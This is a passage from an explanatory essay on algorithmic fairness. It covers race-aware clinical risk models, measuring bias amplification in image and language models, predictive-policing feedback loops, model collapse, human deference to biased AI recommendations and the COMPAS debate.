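The same fact can predict different levels of risk in different groups, and a model that isn't given race or gender has to average across them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found this with family history of colorectal cancer, a known risk factor, in data on 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. Black participants were more likely than white participants to say that they didn't know their family history and less likely to report a case, even though they developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5 per cent over ten years,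 against 1.3 per cent). For many Black patients, then, the family history is blank because nobody asked or nobody knew.

A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 per cent among white participants but made no difference among Black participants. A model without access to race estimated a 26 per cent increase for everyone, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' overall risk. A second model included race and could weight family history differently for each group. Black participants made up 66.1 per cent of the half ranked at highest risk by the first model, and 74.4 per cent of the half ranked at highest risk by the second. If doctors had used the first model's ranking to offer screening, they would have missed Black patients who needed it.

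The second model ranked patients only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.611 instead of 0.608 among Black participants. The gain was mostly in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which people develop the disease. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found a larger calibration error. When a blind model gave Asian patients a 1 per cent risk of diabetes, about 2 per cent of them had it. Adding family history and other facts to the blind model did not fix this, but adding race and ethnicity did.

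The economist Charles Manski argues in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that discarding a useful predictor never helps patients and harms those whose treatment it would have changed. Critics of race correction want a plausible biological cause before a formula uses race, but Manski replies that a prediction can be accurate without one. The critics' worry is understandable, because doctors who used the kidney equation relied on a racial difference that rested on weak data and a mistaken theory. But that is an objection to bad evidence, so it applies less to a difference that researchers have measured well in the patients concerned.

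The same can happen with sex. Suppose an employer's records include 300 women and 100 men who had taken a career break, and 210 of the women and 40 of the men did the job well. A model blind to sex gives all of them a score of 250/400, or 0.63. The women's true rate is 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.65 would reject all the women because of the men's record. A model given each person's sex would accept them. It would also give 0.4 to a man who had stayed at home with his children. Supporters of colour-blindness object to this kind of judgement, and US employment law generally forbids it. Asking applicants why they took the break might serve both sexes better.

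### Comparing blind and aware models

In the medical examples, researchers could settle the question by building both models and comparing their predictions with what happened to the patients. This check is only as reliable as the outcome it uses, as the hiring example shows. The table gives the total squared error of three models, measured first against the managers' decisions and then against whether applicants were qualified.

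| What the model knows besides qualification | Error against the managers' decisions | Error against actual qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 225 | 325 |
| The club | 236.4 | 313.6 |
| Nothing else | 247.5 | 302.5 |

A company that tested the three models against its managers' decisions would conclude that it should give the model each applicant's sex. When the models are tested against applicants' qualifications instead, the ranking reverses, and the model given the least information does best. All three still perform poorly because they were trained on the managers' decisions.

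Comparing the hospital tool that predicted spending with a version that used race would also have been a bad test, because it would have revealed little as long as cost was the outcome. Zink and colleagues likewise warn that adjusting for race may not help if the model is learning to predict a biased label. In their own study, they combined follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records, then repeated the analysis with other definitions of the outcome in case some cancers had gone unrecorded.

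An outcome like that is harder to find in hiring because of the selective-labels problem. A company that uses a model like those of pymetrics could partly address this by advancing a small random sample of the applicants its model would have rejected. It could then compare blind and aware models using those people's performance, separately for each group and position. To do this, the company would need to know the applicants' race and sex, and to judge performance by something more reliable than the opinions of managers it suspects of prejudice.

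## Do models copy the bias in their data or enlarge it?

The managers had hired 60 per cent of the qualified men and 30 per cent of the qualified women, a gap of 30 points. The blind hiring model narrowed the gap to about 15 points in its scores. But with a cut-off of 0.5, only applicants who don't list the club pass, and they make up 90 per cent of the qualified men and 20 per cent of the qualified women.

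Bias amplification is the difference between the two gaps:

bias amplification = disparity in the model's outputs − disparity in its training data

For the company's decisions, it is (90 − 20) − (60 − 30), or 40 points. For the scores, it is 15 − 30, or −15 points. The same model therefore reduces the managers' bias when it only gives scores, but more than doubles it once someone applies the cut-off.

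A model with zero amplification can still be unfair. The scores of the original hiring model, which took each applicant's sex as an input, had an amplification of exactly zero. Measuring amplification mainly helps developers decide what to fix. If a model only copies the bias in its data, they need different data or a different label. If it enlarges the bias, part of the problem is how they trained it or how people use its output.

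### How a tendency becomes a rule

The managers hired 300 of the 550 qualified applicants who don't list the club, or about 55 per cent. Suppose a program has to predict whether the managers hired each of them. If it predicts "hired" for a random 55 per cent, it will be right about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). If it predicts "hired" for all of them, it will be right 55 per cent of the time. A program that developers train or tune to be right as often as possible will therefore predict the more common decision for all 550, even though the managers hired only slightly more than half.

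### Labelling photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, were the first to measure this amplification in programs that label photographs. One of their programs named the activity in a picture and who was doing it. In its training data, men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the cooking pictures and women in the rest. On new pictures from the same collection, the program named a man as the cook 16 per cent of the time, so the gap between women and men doubled from 34 points to 68. For "serving", the men's share fell from 40 per cent to 12.

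For each activity, the researchers measured how much the share of whichever sex was more common in the training data rose in the program's answers. The average rise across 212 activities was 5 percentage points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any increase, but some of the increases were large enough to raise the average. A second program, which labelled objects in the COCO image collection, had an average rise of 3.6 points. Both programs chose all the labels for a picture together, so if the person was hard to make out, a stove could make the program more likely to answer "woman".

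*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found that this measure could get the direction of bias wrong. In COCO, men appeared in 71 per cent of all the pictures but only 56 per cent of those with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as a male object because men appeared in more than half of the oven pictures. When the program identified men in even fewer of these pictures, it strengthened the stereotype, but the measure counted this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

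Their own measure starts from the change in how often a group *a* gets a label *t*:

change = P(model assigns *t* | *a*) − P(*t* | *a*)

A change counts as positive if it strengthens an association already in the data and negative if it weakens one. The measure is the average of these changes over all groups and labels. In the hiring example, the men's rate rises by 30 points and the women's falls by 10. Both changes strengthen the existing association, so the average is 20 points, half the figure that simple subtraction gives. Wang and Russakovsky separately calculate how far the model errs in the other direction, when it predicts a person's sex from the objects around them.

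Separating errors about objects from errors about sex can change the remedy. In the COCO pictures with keyboards, the men's share rose from 70 per cent in the data to 83 per cent in the program's answers. The increase came from the program guessing "man" too often when a picture contained a keyboard, while it labelled keyboards near men too rarely. A developer could stop the wrong guesses by not having the program guess anyone's sex.

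Much of the original finding on COCO also came from the cut-off. The program labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men when the true figure was 71.2. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the totals matched, amplification on the old measure fell from 4 points to 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate repair, which adjusted the answers for a whole set of pictures at once, had reduced it only to 2.1.

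Matching the totals would help the hiring company less. The managers hired 450 people, so the company could choose 450 at random from the 550 who pass. This would select about 74 per cent of the qualified men and 16 per cent of the qualified women, a gap still 27 points wider than the managers'.

Small amplifications may also be due to chance. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same models several times from different random starting points and found that accuracy barely changed while amplification varied a lot. They also checked 48 recent papers on fairness and found that 25 gave no margin of error.

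### When training enlarges a bias

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created biases of known size to find out when training itself amplifies bias. They divided ordinary pictures into two classes and inverted some to create two artificial groups. In one experiment they inverted 80 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other, so a program could be right 80 per cent of the time by checking only whether a picture was inverted.

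Programs amplified the bias most strongly early in training, when they had learned to spot the inversion but not the objects. Amplification fell as they got better at recognizing the objects. When the researchers had the programs predict the inversion instead, with the object as the irrelevant clue, the programs reduced the bias early in training. The researchers also blended a picture showing the group with one showing the class, and amplification appeared only when the group picture was clearly more visible. Photographs of people may often meet this condition, because it can be easier to see whether someone looks like a man or a woman than what they are doing.

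Very small and very large models amplified bias more. The small ones could probably learn only the easy clue, while Hall and colleagues tentatively link the large ones' amplification to overconfidence. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. One training setting gave the best accuracy at one value and the least amplification at another, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept more bias than necessary. These results come from sorting images into two classes, with invented groups, and the researchers don't assume that they carry over to language models.

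Real data can produce the same effect when it contains few successful examples from a group. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained programs to mark written answers from California's eighth-grade science test. Pupils who were still learning English wrote about 14 per cent of the answers and rarely got the top mark. On all five questions, the gap in top marks between these pupils and the others was wider when the programs did the marking than when humans did. It grew by 1.2 percentage points on average, a relative increase of 3.4 to 9.0 per cent. The researchers deliberately used only 1 per cent of the available training answers, so a program trained on more data might do better.

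They also show that amplification consists entirely of errors. Let FP be the share of a group that the model passes although the record says no, and FN the share that it fails although the record says yes. For the hiring company,

bias amplification = (FP for men − FP for women) + (FN for women − FN for men)

Of the 500 qualified men, the cut-off passes 180 whom the managers had rejected (36 per cent) and fails 30 whom they had hired (6 per cent). Of the 500 qualified women, it passes 70 whom the managers had rejected (14 per cent) and fails 120 whom they had hired (24 per cent). The difference between men and women is 22 points for the first kind of error and 18 for the second, which add up to the same 40 points as before. A model that predicted every decision correctly would not amplify the bias, however prejudiced the decisions were.

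To reduce amplification, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite top-scoring answers by fluent speakers in the style of English learners, and added 20 of these to the training data for each question. Amplification fell on four of the five questions and rose slightly on the other. Duplicating the few real examples reduced it less reliably.

### Captions, prompts and settings in image generators

The best-known examples of amplification come from image generators. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) found in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that ordinary prompts produced stereotyped pictures even if they mentioned only a trait, an occupation or an object. The stereotypes persisted when users asked for the opposite and when companies added guardrails. For instance, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users'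 prompts for DALL-E 2, but Biderman and colleagues say this left the underlying bias intact.

But Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues point out in *How I Met Your Bias* (2026) that Bianchi and colleagues compared the generated pictures with real-world statistics. A generator's pictures can be more stereotyped than the world simply because its training pictures are.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection of captioned images it was trained on. Stable Diffusion at first seemed to amplify the link between sex and occupation considerably. But LAION's captions often mention a person's sex, and the researchers' prompts did not. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women, and 20 of the women's captions say "female engineer". Of the 80 pictures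 captioned just "engineer", only 10 show women. If a generator copied this collection faithfully, 12.5 per cent of its pictures for the prompt "engineer" would show women, which looks like amplification when compared with 30 per cent.

When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for such differences between captions and prompts, amplification dropped drastically, though some remained. Someone who types "engineer" still gets mostly men, but the finding suggests a different repair, since a developer could rewrite the captions without changing the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues predicted most of the variation in image models' gender bias from the training pictures, but their result can't show how much amplification is left, because a generator that doubled every gap in its data would still be perfectly predictable from that data.

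Roos and colleagues, whose work first appeared in December 2025, showed that an image generator's bias can change without retraining. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and a setting called guidance controls how much it exaggerates the difference between them. Strong guidance makes pictures match the prompt better but pushes them towards the typical example, much as the cut-off pushed the hiring company towards the more common answer.

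In experiments by Roos and colleagues on collections with known biases, strong guidance made exceptions to the bias rarer than they were in the training data, while weak guidance with few steps made them more common. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, and kept rising after the quality of the pictures had stopped improving. They did not work out what share of the lawyers in the training data were men, so even the lower figure might be an amplification.

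### Language models and the choice of comparison

Wang and Russakovsky showed how much measured amplification depends on the standard of comparison. They tested FitBERT, a program that uses the language model BERT to fill in blanks, on sentences that linked occupations with pronouns. For the same answers, amplification was 13.7 points when compared with an equal split of "he" and "she", and 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 3.1, when compared with Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data. There was no amplification when the answers were compared with US labour statistics.

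*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further training on notes from a Boston hospital. The model filled blanks in 98 sentences from such notes, with the patient described as, for example, a Black woman or a white man. Soetan reports that 21 of the 32 significant differences in the model's predictions ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients' (15.4 versus 7.8 times per 10,000 words), but the model rated the word less likely for a Black woman than for a white man.

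Soetan calls this amplification, but it is mostly reversal by the definition used here. If the notes associate "refused" with Black patients and the model associates it with white men, the model has a different bias rather than an enlarged one, and it could still affect care. The mismatch doesn't prove that the model created this bias, which could have come from Wikipedia and the other text BERT was trained on before the hospital notes.

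Soetan also appears to have counted only about 2,100 words of notes on Asian patients, since every rate for them is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000. The paper reports 32 significant results in one place and 17 in another. Soetan acknowledges that phrases such as "Black female patient" may be rare in real notes and that the counts ignore context.

An experiment with invented groups avoids the problem of finding the right training text, because no text could have taught a model prejudice about them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models assign tasks to members of such groups, which did not differ in ability. The models still began to sort the groups into different tasks, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants.

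The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. If a model happens to give a job to someone from one group and it goes well, the safe choice is to pick that group again. The model then never learns that the others would have done as well, which creates a small feedback loop within a single experiment. Human participants do the same, so the models may have learned from human text to stick with early successes, even though they could not have learned the particular prejudice from it.

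### Does bias grow with each generation of models?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) make the broadest claim in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, calling language models "not just mirrors but amplifiers of bias." They say that studies typically find larger effects in the models than in either the training data or the people who wrote it, and that many of the biases grow with each new generation of models. If they are right, cleaning the training data will not be enough to remove the bias.

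Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five studies as evidence that models amplify bias. Bianchi and colleagues used population statistics. Valentin Hofmann and others studied dialect, and the commentary compares their results with what people today will openly say about African Americans. Two other studies are about cognitive dissonance and moral decisions, not prejudice against a group, and the last is about judging character from faces. Marin-Llobet and colleagues complain that researchers did nearly all the work they describe without access to training data. Such studies can show that a model is more biased than people in an experiment, but not that it is more biased than its data, which may well include things people would never tell a psychologist.

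The claim about generations has some direct support from Wu and colleagues, who found that newer and larger models divided the invented groups more unfairly. The commentary also cites evidence that hidden bias grows with model size, but a company's new model can be smaller than its old one. Some résumé audits don't fit well with the claim that bias is generally worsening. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), for example, found minimal average discrimination against minority groups. But an audit at one point in time can't establish a trend in either direction. That requires running the same test on successive models, which is why Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to keep old models available.

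### What access to training data would settle

The studies differ in what they compare a model's outputs with, and their results differ accordingly.

| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Training data | Amplification, large for some activities |
| Wang and Russakovsky | Training data, equal shares or labour statistics | Depends on the cut-off and the comparison |
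| Hall and colleagues | Data with a bias of known size | Amplification or reduction, depending on the task and the training |
| Wang and colleagues | Marks given by people | Small amplification |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Population statistics | Amplification |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Training data, allowing for captions | Much less amplification than first appeared |
| Roos and colleagues | Training data, or the same model with other settings | Amplification or reduction, depending on the settings |
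| Soetan | Word counts in part of the training data | Mostly reversal |
| Wu and colleagues | Human participants | More bias than in people |

Researchers who could examine the training data mostly found that models amplified its bias only modestly on average, or that the amplification depended on a setting someone could change. The boldest claims of amplification come from comparing models with the population or with human judges instead. Outsiders can make only those comparisons for the leading chatbots, because the companies don't release the training data.

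With access to the training text, researchers could count how often it links a group with a trait and compare that with the model's answers, provided they compare similarly worded text and prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues did. Copies of the model saved at successive stages of training would show where the bias changes. Biderman and colleagues write that each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which tested hiring decisions by models from ten providers, suggests that methods meant to improve a model's decisions may also introduce biases that many models share. To establish the cause, researchers would have to retrain a model on altered data, which they can afford to do only with small models.

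Even a developer with full access would not yet know how to get a chosen result. Biderman and colleagues imagine someone who wants an image generator to match the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. Training it on pictures with those proportions is not enough, and the researchers know of no training method that reliably produces the desired result.

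## Do biased decisions produce data that confirm them?

In a feedback loop, a model's decisions shape the data used to train its next version, so the new data can seem to confirm an early error. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police patrol there. Officers record some crimes only because they are present to see them. If the software learns from those records, extra patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime, and the software then recommends still more patrols.

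### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With *n* for a district's number of balls and λ for the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

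*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose the districts have equal crime and start with one ball each. The table follows one possible run.

| Latest recorded crime | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| In A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| In A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| In B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
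| In A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| In A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Such a run is not unusual, because after two recorded crimes there is a two-in-three chance that one district has three balls and the other has one. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so the split settles at a level set by early luck. From this start, every long-run split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with at least three-quarters of the patrols. The police never discover that the districts are alike, because they count recorded crimes without allowing for how often they patrolled each district.

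With a longer history, the starting records affect the outcome more than chance does. Ensign and colleagues used two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. If crime in the two districts were equal, the first would still receive roughly 62 per cent of the patrols indefinitely, so the loop would preserve the old disparity without enlarging it.

When crime rates differ, the loop enlarges the disparity. If a visit to A finds a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent, B eventually gets all the patrols, though its crime justifies only 52 per cent of them. This can take a long time. If each district starts with 100 balls, the model implies that B will have only about 61 per cent of the balls after 26,000 recorded crimes. The shift is faster when the crime rates differ more or when old records are discarded. In a simulation based on estimated drug use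 in the two Oakland districts, drug use in the first justified 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When old balls were gradually removed from the urn, the simulation converged on sending every patrol there.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because they can come from districts without a patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first district about 60 per cent of patrols, close to the correct figure. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate. The researchers also ran the published algorithm from PredPol, a leading policing software company, and found that it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reported crimes.

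Their correction is to discard a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled places. Suppose officers spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and record one crime on a tenth of the days in each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then keep each record from A with a probability of 10 per cent, B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability of 90 per cent, A's share. On average that leaves nine records from each district, which correctly shows equal crime. A police force can do this without access to the software's inner workings because only the input changes. The method wastes data, and an alternative is to keep every record but give more weight to those from rarely visited places. Neither method can help with a district that officers never visit.

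### Drug crime in Oakland, burglary in Los Angeles

The urn model does not include race, but Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined racial disparities by running PredPol's algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. For comparison, they used a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

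That result shows the algorithm copying a disparity. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data for the following days. The algorithm then forecast more crime in the targeted areas than elsewhere, by a growing margin. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum points out that this finding would hold even if the drug-use estimates were wrong. But it does depend on the assumed 20 per cent increase.

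In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answers that reports from the public are skewed too, since some communities call the police more readily than others. The Markup (2021) adds that the Oakland study used no predictions that a police force had received.

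Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used data from real patrols in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Whether software or a police analyst chose the boxes was randomized by day, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. Both the software and the analysts were trying to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

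| Arrests of Black, Latino and white people | Analyst's map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Total inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 48.5% | 55.8% |

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly with and without the software, either across the divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40), though the samples inside the boxes are small and the test could have missed a moderate difference there. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the software, but it had picked places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were no higher. Because the divisions' totals barely changed, the software seems to have moved arrests rather than added them.

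The trial is good evidence that this software, used for these crimes, did not bias arrests more than the analysts did. It can't show whether the analysts' patrols were biased, and it did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because the software and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and presumably worked from the same crime records. Any distortion that built up over months would have affected both the software's days and the analysts' days. The Markup describes the research as the work of PredPol's founders, who had an interest in the result.

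The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lum and Isaac examined a crime that police mostly find themselves, while Brantingham and colleagues examined crimes that victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if police use such software for arrests or for offences that leave officers more discretion.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

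Text and image models can form a feedback loop without decisions by police or employers, because developers collect training data from a web that now contains the output of earlier models. Rare cases disappear first, a gradual loss that researchers call model collapse. Suppose an image generator shows a woman in 2 per cent of its pictures of pilots, and a developer trains the next generator on 100 of those pictures. There is a 13 per cent chance that none of them shows a woman, in which case no later model in the chain can learn from its data that women fly planes.

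Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of models in which each learned from its predecessor's pictures, labels or both. One experiment used pictures of celebrities' faces, labelled as attractive or not. Accuracy fell by 15 per cent, and the sex that the researchers treated as the disadvantaged group disappeared from the generated faces. Part of the damage came from the first generator, which already misrepresented the real photographs. With simpler pictures of coloured digits, accuracy fell more slowly, by about 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations, but the gap in error rates between the colour groups still grew.

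Most worryingly, when the researchers tested each classifier against the labels its predecessor had produced, it seemed almost perfectly accurate, with no gap between groups. A developer who did not know where the labels came from would have concluded that the system was fair.

Mixing in equal amounts of real data greatly slowed the decline. Choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label appeared about equally often usually did the same. This second remedy failed on a collection of faces from seven racial groups because the first generator had produced too few usable faces of people who weren't white.

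*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a medical image generator trained repeatedly on its own output. Men made up 53 per cent of the patients in the real images and 70 per cent in the fourth generation of generated images, where patients' ages also clustered around 60. A diagnostic program trained on such images would probably do worse for women and for very young or old patients.

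Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did the same with a small language model and short professional biographies. The model was given the opening words of real biographies, wrote the rest, and was then trained on the results. After each of five rounds, the researchers tested how well it identified occupations from real biographies. Their measure of the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model came to identify female nurses more accurately than male nurses, and male professors more accurately than female professors. When each round started again from the original model, the gap rose less, to 17.9.

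Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual warning signs appear, because the model got steadily better at predicting its training text. But that text was increasingly the model's own writing, which is easy for it to predict. The model's score on a test of general knowledge also fell from 42 to 32 per cent. Bias did not grow consistently, either. In a version where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth.

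In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) found that bias can also shrink. They gave a language model 50 instructions, such as to describe a nurse's duties, had it write new ones based on them, and repeated this twice with its own output. On a measure based on word embeddings, bias rose by 36 per cent when the first instructions had little bias and fell by 26 per cent when they had a lot. The researchers think that the text drifts towards a level of bias characteristic of the model. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, bias rose by 71 per cent when it started low and hardly changed when it started high. The researchers did not retrain the model between rounds, so its own bias could not grow. The experiment therefore tested the effect of reusing a model's output as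 prompts, but not of training the next model on it.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto offer a way to predict which feedback loops will amplify bias. They found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. If 70 per cent of the engineers in a collection are men and a generator draws men 70 per cent of the time, the share of men in the next collection will be about the same. If the generator always draws the most typical engineer, it will produce a collection of men.

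### People who follow a biased recommendation

Companies often present human review as a safeguard because a person can overrule a biased program, but this breaks the loop only if people do overrule it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, with 528 people across 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, participants read five résumés and picked three candidates to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student or heritage groups indicated their race. The AI recommendations were simulated, some of them based on preferences that real language models had shown.

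With no recommendations or neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the recommendations moderately favoured one group, participants' choices shifted to match, whichever group it was. When the program recommended only one group, participants still picked that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor.

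These are large effects, though the study's design probably contributed to them. The researchers had matched the white and non-white candidates' work histories for quality, so participants could follow the program without choosing a weaker candidate, and its recommendation was one of the few differences between them. A recruiter who will have to work with the person hired may examine the candidates more closely, but real shortlists also contain many candidates who are hard to tell apart.

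Participants who first took an implicit association test were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests companies could include such tests in hiring training. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says she doesn't want to put all the responsibility on people who use AI.

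*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. Participants who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, often without noticing. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people, both because the AI systems exaggerated the biases they had learned and because of how people regard AI. According to The Debrief, participants were less easily influenced when the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from a person. Accurate AI systems, however, improved people's judgements.

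Marin-Llobet and colleagues combine such findings into a loop in which biased recommendations change people's decisions, those decisions become training data, and the next model is more biased than the last. The first step has good experimental support. But Wilson and colleagues did not train a new model on their participants' choices, so their experiment can't show whether the bias would have grown. When the program recommended only the favoured group, participants picked that group 90 per cent of the time, which made them slightly less biased than the program. If that were typical, each round of human review would weaken the bias a little but leave most of it in place.

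### When a loop corrects itself

New data can correct a model's errors if the outcome becomes known regardless of the decision. A burglary victim will usually call the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so a wrong forecast shows up in the records. But an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job, which is the selective-labels problem again.

A feedback loop can also weaken itself if acting on a prediction prevents the predicted crime. In the Los Angeles trial, time spent patrolling the areas the software marked was associated with an average drop in crime of 7.4 per cent. If patrols deter burglars, reported burglaries fall where officers go, and the software will start sending them elsewhere. Patrols have the opposite effect on records of drug possession, which increase when officers are there to make arrests.

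Where neither condition holds, some random selection helps. Suppose the police in the urn model send one patrol in ten to a district chosen by a coin toss. If the districts have equal crime, their records drift back towards an even split. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the second district ends up with about 70 per cent of the records instead of all of them. This is still well above the correct 52 per cent, because earlier records still determine where most patrols go. The police would do better to estimate crime from the random patrols alone, or to adjust each district's records for how often officers visited it.

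None of the studies described here followed a working system through several rounds of retraining, so they can't show how much feedback loops matter in practice. A police force could find out by using the software in some districts and not others for several years, and logging every patrol and crime. It would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where officers go. Lum and Isaac note that national victim surveys are little help in detecting bias within a city, so the city would have to survey its own residents. If the loop is real, recorded crime in the heavily patrolled districts should rise relative to surveyed crime each year, and rise faster where officers follow the software.

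## When groups differ in the data, is an unequal prediction prejudiced?

Many American courts use programs that estimate how likely the police are to arrest a defendant again. COMPAS, the program that ProPublica investigated in 2016, rates people from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and their criminal records, but not their race. In Broward County, Florida, judges used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Northpointe, which sold it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

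ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares defendants' scores with their arrest records over the next two years. The reporters counted any new arrest as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets, and grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
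| Rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low-risk, among those arrested again (miss rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher-risk (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants higher-risk about twice as often as white defendants, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have had a low score than Black defendants who did. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since police later arrested 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants with that rating. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was also calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the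 same score had similar rates of arrest. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed all of these findings on the same data.

ProPublica and Northpointe grouped the same people differently. ProPublica started with the people who had no new arrest and checked how they had been rated, while Northpointe started with the ratings and checked whether new arrests followed. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was thinking of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified.

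ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also misinterprets likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders rated higher-risk by the share of non-reoffenders rated higher-risk. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The response concludes that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own counts show that 59 per cent of higher-scored white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of higher-scored Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a rating should change a judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The lower ratio for Black defendants does suggest that the rating was less informative about them.

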